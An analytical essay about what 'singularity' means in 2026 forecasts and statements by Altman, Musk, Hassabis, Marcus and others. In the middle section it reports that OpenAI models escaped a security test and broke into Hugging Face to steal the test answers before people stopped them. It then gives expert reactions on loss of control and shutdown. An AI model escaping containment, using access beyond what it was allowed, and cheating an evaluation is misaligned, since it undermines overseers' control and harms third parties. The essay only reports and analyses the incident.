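On Soft Machines, Jones argues that the idea of a technological break in human experience owes a great deal to religion. The Big Bang and the possible collapse of the universe are singularities at the beginning and end of time, where religion places creation and the end of the world. Other critics mock the idea as "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful out of the world. The resemblance is closest in Kurzweil, who gives a date and predicts the end of ordinary life and something like immortality for those who merge with machines.

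A forecast can resemble prophecy and still be correct. The resemblance helps explain why people might believe a forecast on thin evidence, or keep believing it after its date has passed. It has little bearing on measurable claims, such as the claim that each doubling of software capability comes sooner than the last. Yudkowsky complained about critics who dismiss the whole subject as "geek religion" without having learned any of its three theses.

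Defenders can answer that "singularity" has a legitimate use in marking the point where a model stops applying. Vinge explained his choice of the word this way, and a reader of Hossenfelder's post defended it on the same grounds. The regime-change reading of hyperbolic growth also relies on this idea.

The defence works only for speakers who have a model, as von Foerster and his colleagues did. Even they cannot learn anything about what comes next from the model's failure.

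### Replacing the word with the claim

One way to decide whether a speaker is borrowing force is to replace "singularity" with the exact claim. If nothing is missing, the word was harmless shorthand. Otherwise, the speaker either left out part of the claim or created an impression without giving evidence for it.

Von Foerster and his colleagues don't need the word "singularity", because "the fitted curve becomes infinite in November 2026" expresses their whole result. Kurzweil doesn't need it for his 2045 forecast either, which is clearer as "people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines".

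The most important use of "singularity" today is for a rapid, hard-to-predict change in what AI systems can do. This use can have a precise meaning of its own. It could mean, for example, that within six months the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time will rise tenfold, and that forecasters asked a year earlier will have put the chance of this below 5 percent. That claim is bold, since a doubling time of 89 days would produce only about a fourfold rise, but people could check it without using physics.

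A rapid, hard-to-predict change in capability is much less than most people mean by a singularity. If a program surprised everyone by going from novice to champion at an obscure card game in a week, that would be such a change, but nobody would call it a singularity. To claim a turning point in history, a speaker has to add that the change extends to most human abilities, will keep going, or can't be undone. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A speaker who only says "singularity" invites listeners to assume all of them.

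Some forecasters already do without the word "singularity". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi points out that people who compare AI timelines are often talking about different milestones. In November 2026 he gave a little under a 50 percent chance that an AI system able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027. Calling this milestone "the singularity" would only make the forecast harder to check.

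### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Altman opens his June 2025 essay by claiming that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. The rest of the essay supports a narrower claim, that AI tools already help people build better AI and that Altman expects this to lead gradually to superintelligence. He calls the process a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from a system that updates its own code without human help.

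Altman can't be using "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, because he makes predictions. He expected systems that produce new insights in 2026, possibly robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He also writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is as true of 1985 as of 2025, so his curve doesn't single out the present.

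Removing the phrase "event horizon" from Altman's essay also removes the claim of irreversibility, for which he gives no argument. Marcus objects in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the essay contradicts itself and never defines "singularity". He is right about the missing definition, but the event horizon and the smooth curve are compatible, since a traveller can cross a horizon without noticing anything.

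Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Altman followed his July 2026 remark about being in the singularity with "This is the moment." That is harder to reconcile with the essay from a year earlier, because a transition that happens bit by bit has no such moment.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the answers. Business Insider asked researchers whether Altman was right. As Shivam reports them, their replies depend on what each takes "singularity" to mean.

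Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that AI had not reached the threshold and that Altman didn't really believe it had. He pointed out that Altman had recently expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This reply is strong if the singularity requires AI systems to take over their own development, but weak if Altman meant only that technology is changing very fast.

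Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." That is true if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion or the arrival of greater-than-human minds, but some versions of accelerating change require only rapid progress. Yampolskiy therefore disagrees with Altman about what the word means, though the two could agree on every fact about AI.

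James Barrat, who has written about the dangers of AI, was the only one of these respondents to agree with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face breach, in which AI systems escaped a test and attacked another company before people stopped them, as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". The breach was a serious but temporary failure of control, and it did not require greater-than-human intelligence.

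Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity includes loss of control but also requires AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. He noted that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down. Ajay Agrawal, of the University of Toronto, similarly said that AI systems "do not want anything". Good's definition doesn't require a machine to set its own goals or sustain itself, so a machine that only did what people asked could still start an intelligence explosion.

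Musk's statement is harder to assess because it contains little besides the word itself. On 22 July 2026 he wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity", in response to a post about recent advances in AI. The context supports only the reading "AI is advancing quickly". Marcus points out that Musk had made similar remarks in January, in 2025, and as far back as 2017. If the statement was already true in 2017, the advances of 2026 cannot have made it true.

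In May 2026 Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. This commits him to the view that the singularity has not arrived, which Altman and Musk deny. Marcus calls Hassabis's phrase safer, and it is, partly because Hassabis did not say how far off the singularity is.

Marcus also went through several definitions in turn, which the executives did not. He found that AI was far from Good's ultraintelligent machine, since by his own count it could do no more than two of ten difficult tasks from a bet he had made. He also found that people had not merged with machines, could still see ahead and could still turn the systems off. He added that the promised age of abundance had not come, although abundance is a predicted result of the singularity, not a definition of it.

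Marcus's list omits a test of whether technology is accelerating, the claim for which the executives have the best evidence. He considers growth that "accelerates beyond human control" but tests only the part about control. He notes that employers are rehiring after cutting jobs, but this is evidence about how well AI replaces workers today, and AI could still be improving quickly.

### Later statements, August to November 2026

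In an August letter to investors, the founders of the payments company Stripe wrote that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. According to Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, they admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". As evidence, they reported that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe's Atlas service had more than doubled, sign-ups to Stripe had risen by 50 percent in a year, and the typical new business was earning 50 percent more than the typical 2025 business had at the same stage.

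The claim is that people are starting more businesses through Stripe and that those businesses are growing faster. Unlike Altman's and Musk's claims, it is measurable and has a date. It is much closer to the business usage that Transpolitica describes than to Kurzweil's upheaval in all of human life. One year of faster growth can't show whether the rate will keep rising or level off, and some of the increase could come from Stripe winning customers from its competitors.

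Business figures are also a poor guide to what is happening in AI laboratories. Axios pointed out that even a rapid intelligence explosion in the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and people have to decide when to trust systems that keep changing. Stripe's figures could therefore stay flat through the early part of an explosion. They could also rise without one.

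Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Kahn reports that Clark quoted Vinge as defining it as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to follow. Vinge's own definition requires minds greater than human, so Clark's version is considerably weaker but easier to test.

Mathematics offers the best case for using the word "singularity". In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn says mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. An accurate replacement for the word in this field would be "AI now produces some mathematics faster than mathematicians can absorb it".

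Whether people can keep up depends on how often such releases come. If mathematicians can absorb 400 such papers a year, they would clear a single release of 722 in less than two years. But if AI systems produced that many every month, the backlog would grow by more than 8,000 papers a year.

In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) bases his case on results that people working with AI announced during one week in November, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. He notes that these claims need caution. If they hold up, they will show that AI can do outstanding work in several fields. But one week's results can't show that progress is speeding up unless someone compares them with results chosen the same way from earlier weeks.

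Kahn suggests that whether humanity is in the singularity may be a matter of interpretation, but that the extraordinary acceleration of change is beyond dispute. Whether change is accelerating, however, depends on which quantity is measured. On Epoch's index of AI capabilities, for example, progress is fast but no longer clearly accelerating.

At the end of November, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, reportedly said that recursive self-improvement is producing gains in intelligence so quickly that "I can't keep up with it", and that this is happening "now, this month". The quotation is second-hand, from a post on X reproduced in *What is the singularity?* (Mark, 2026). Mark uses "singularity" as the heading, but the quoted words don't include it.

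Schmidt's claim specifies a cause and a time. The cause has some support. According to a report quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. But Schmidt's difficulty in keeping up is one observer's experience, and people who work on these systems every day may follow them better. A month is also too short to show that each improvement speeds up the next.
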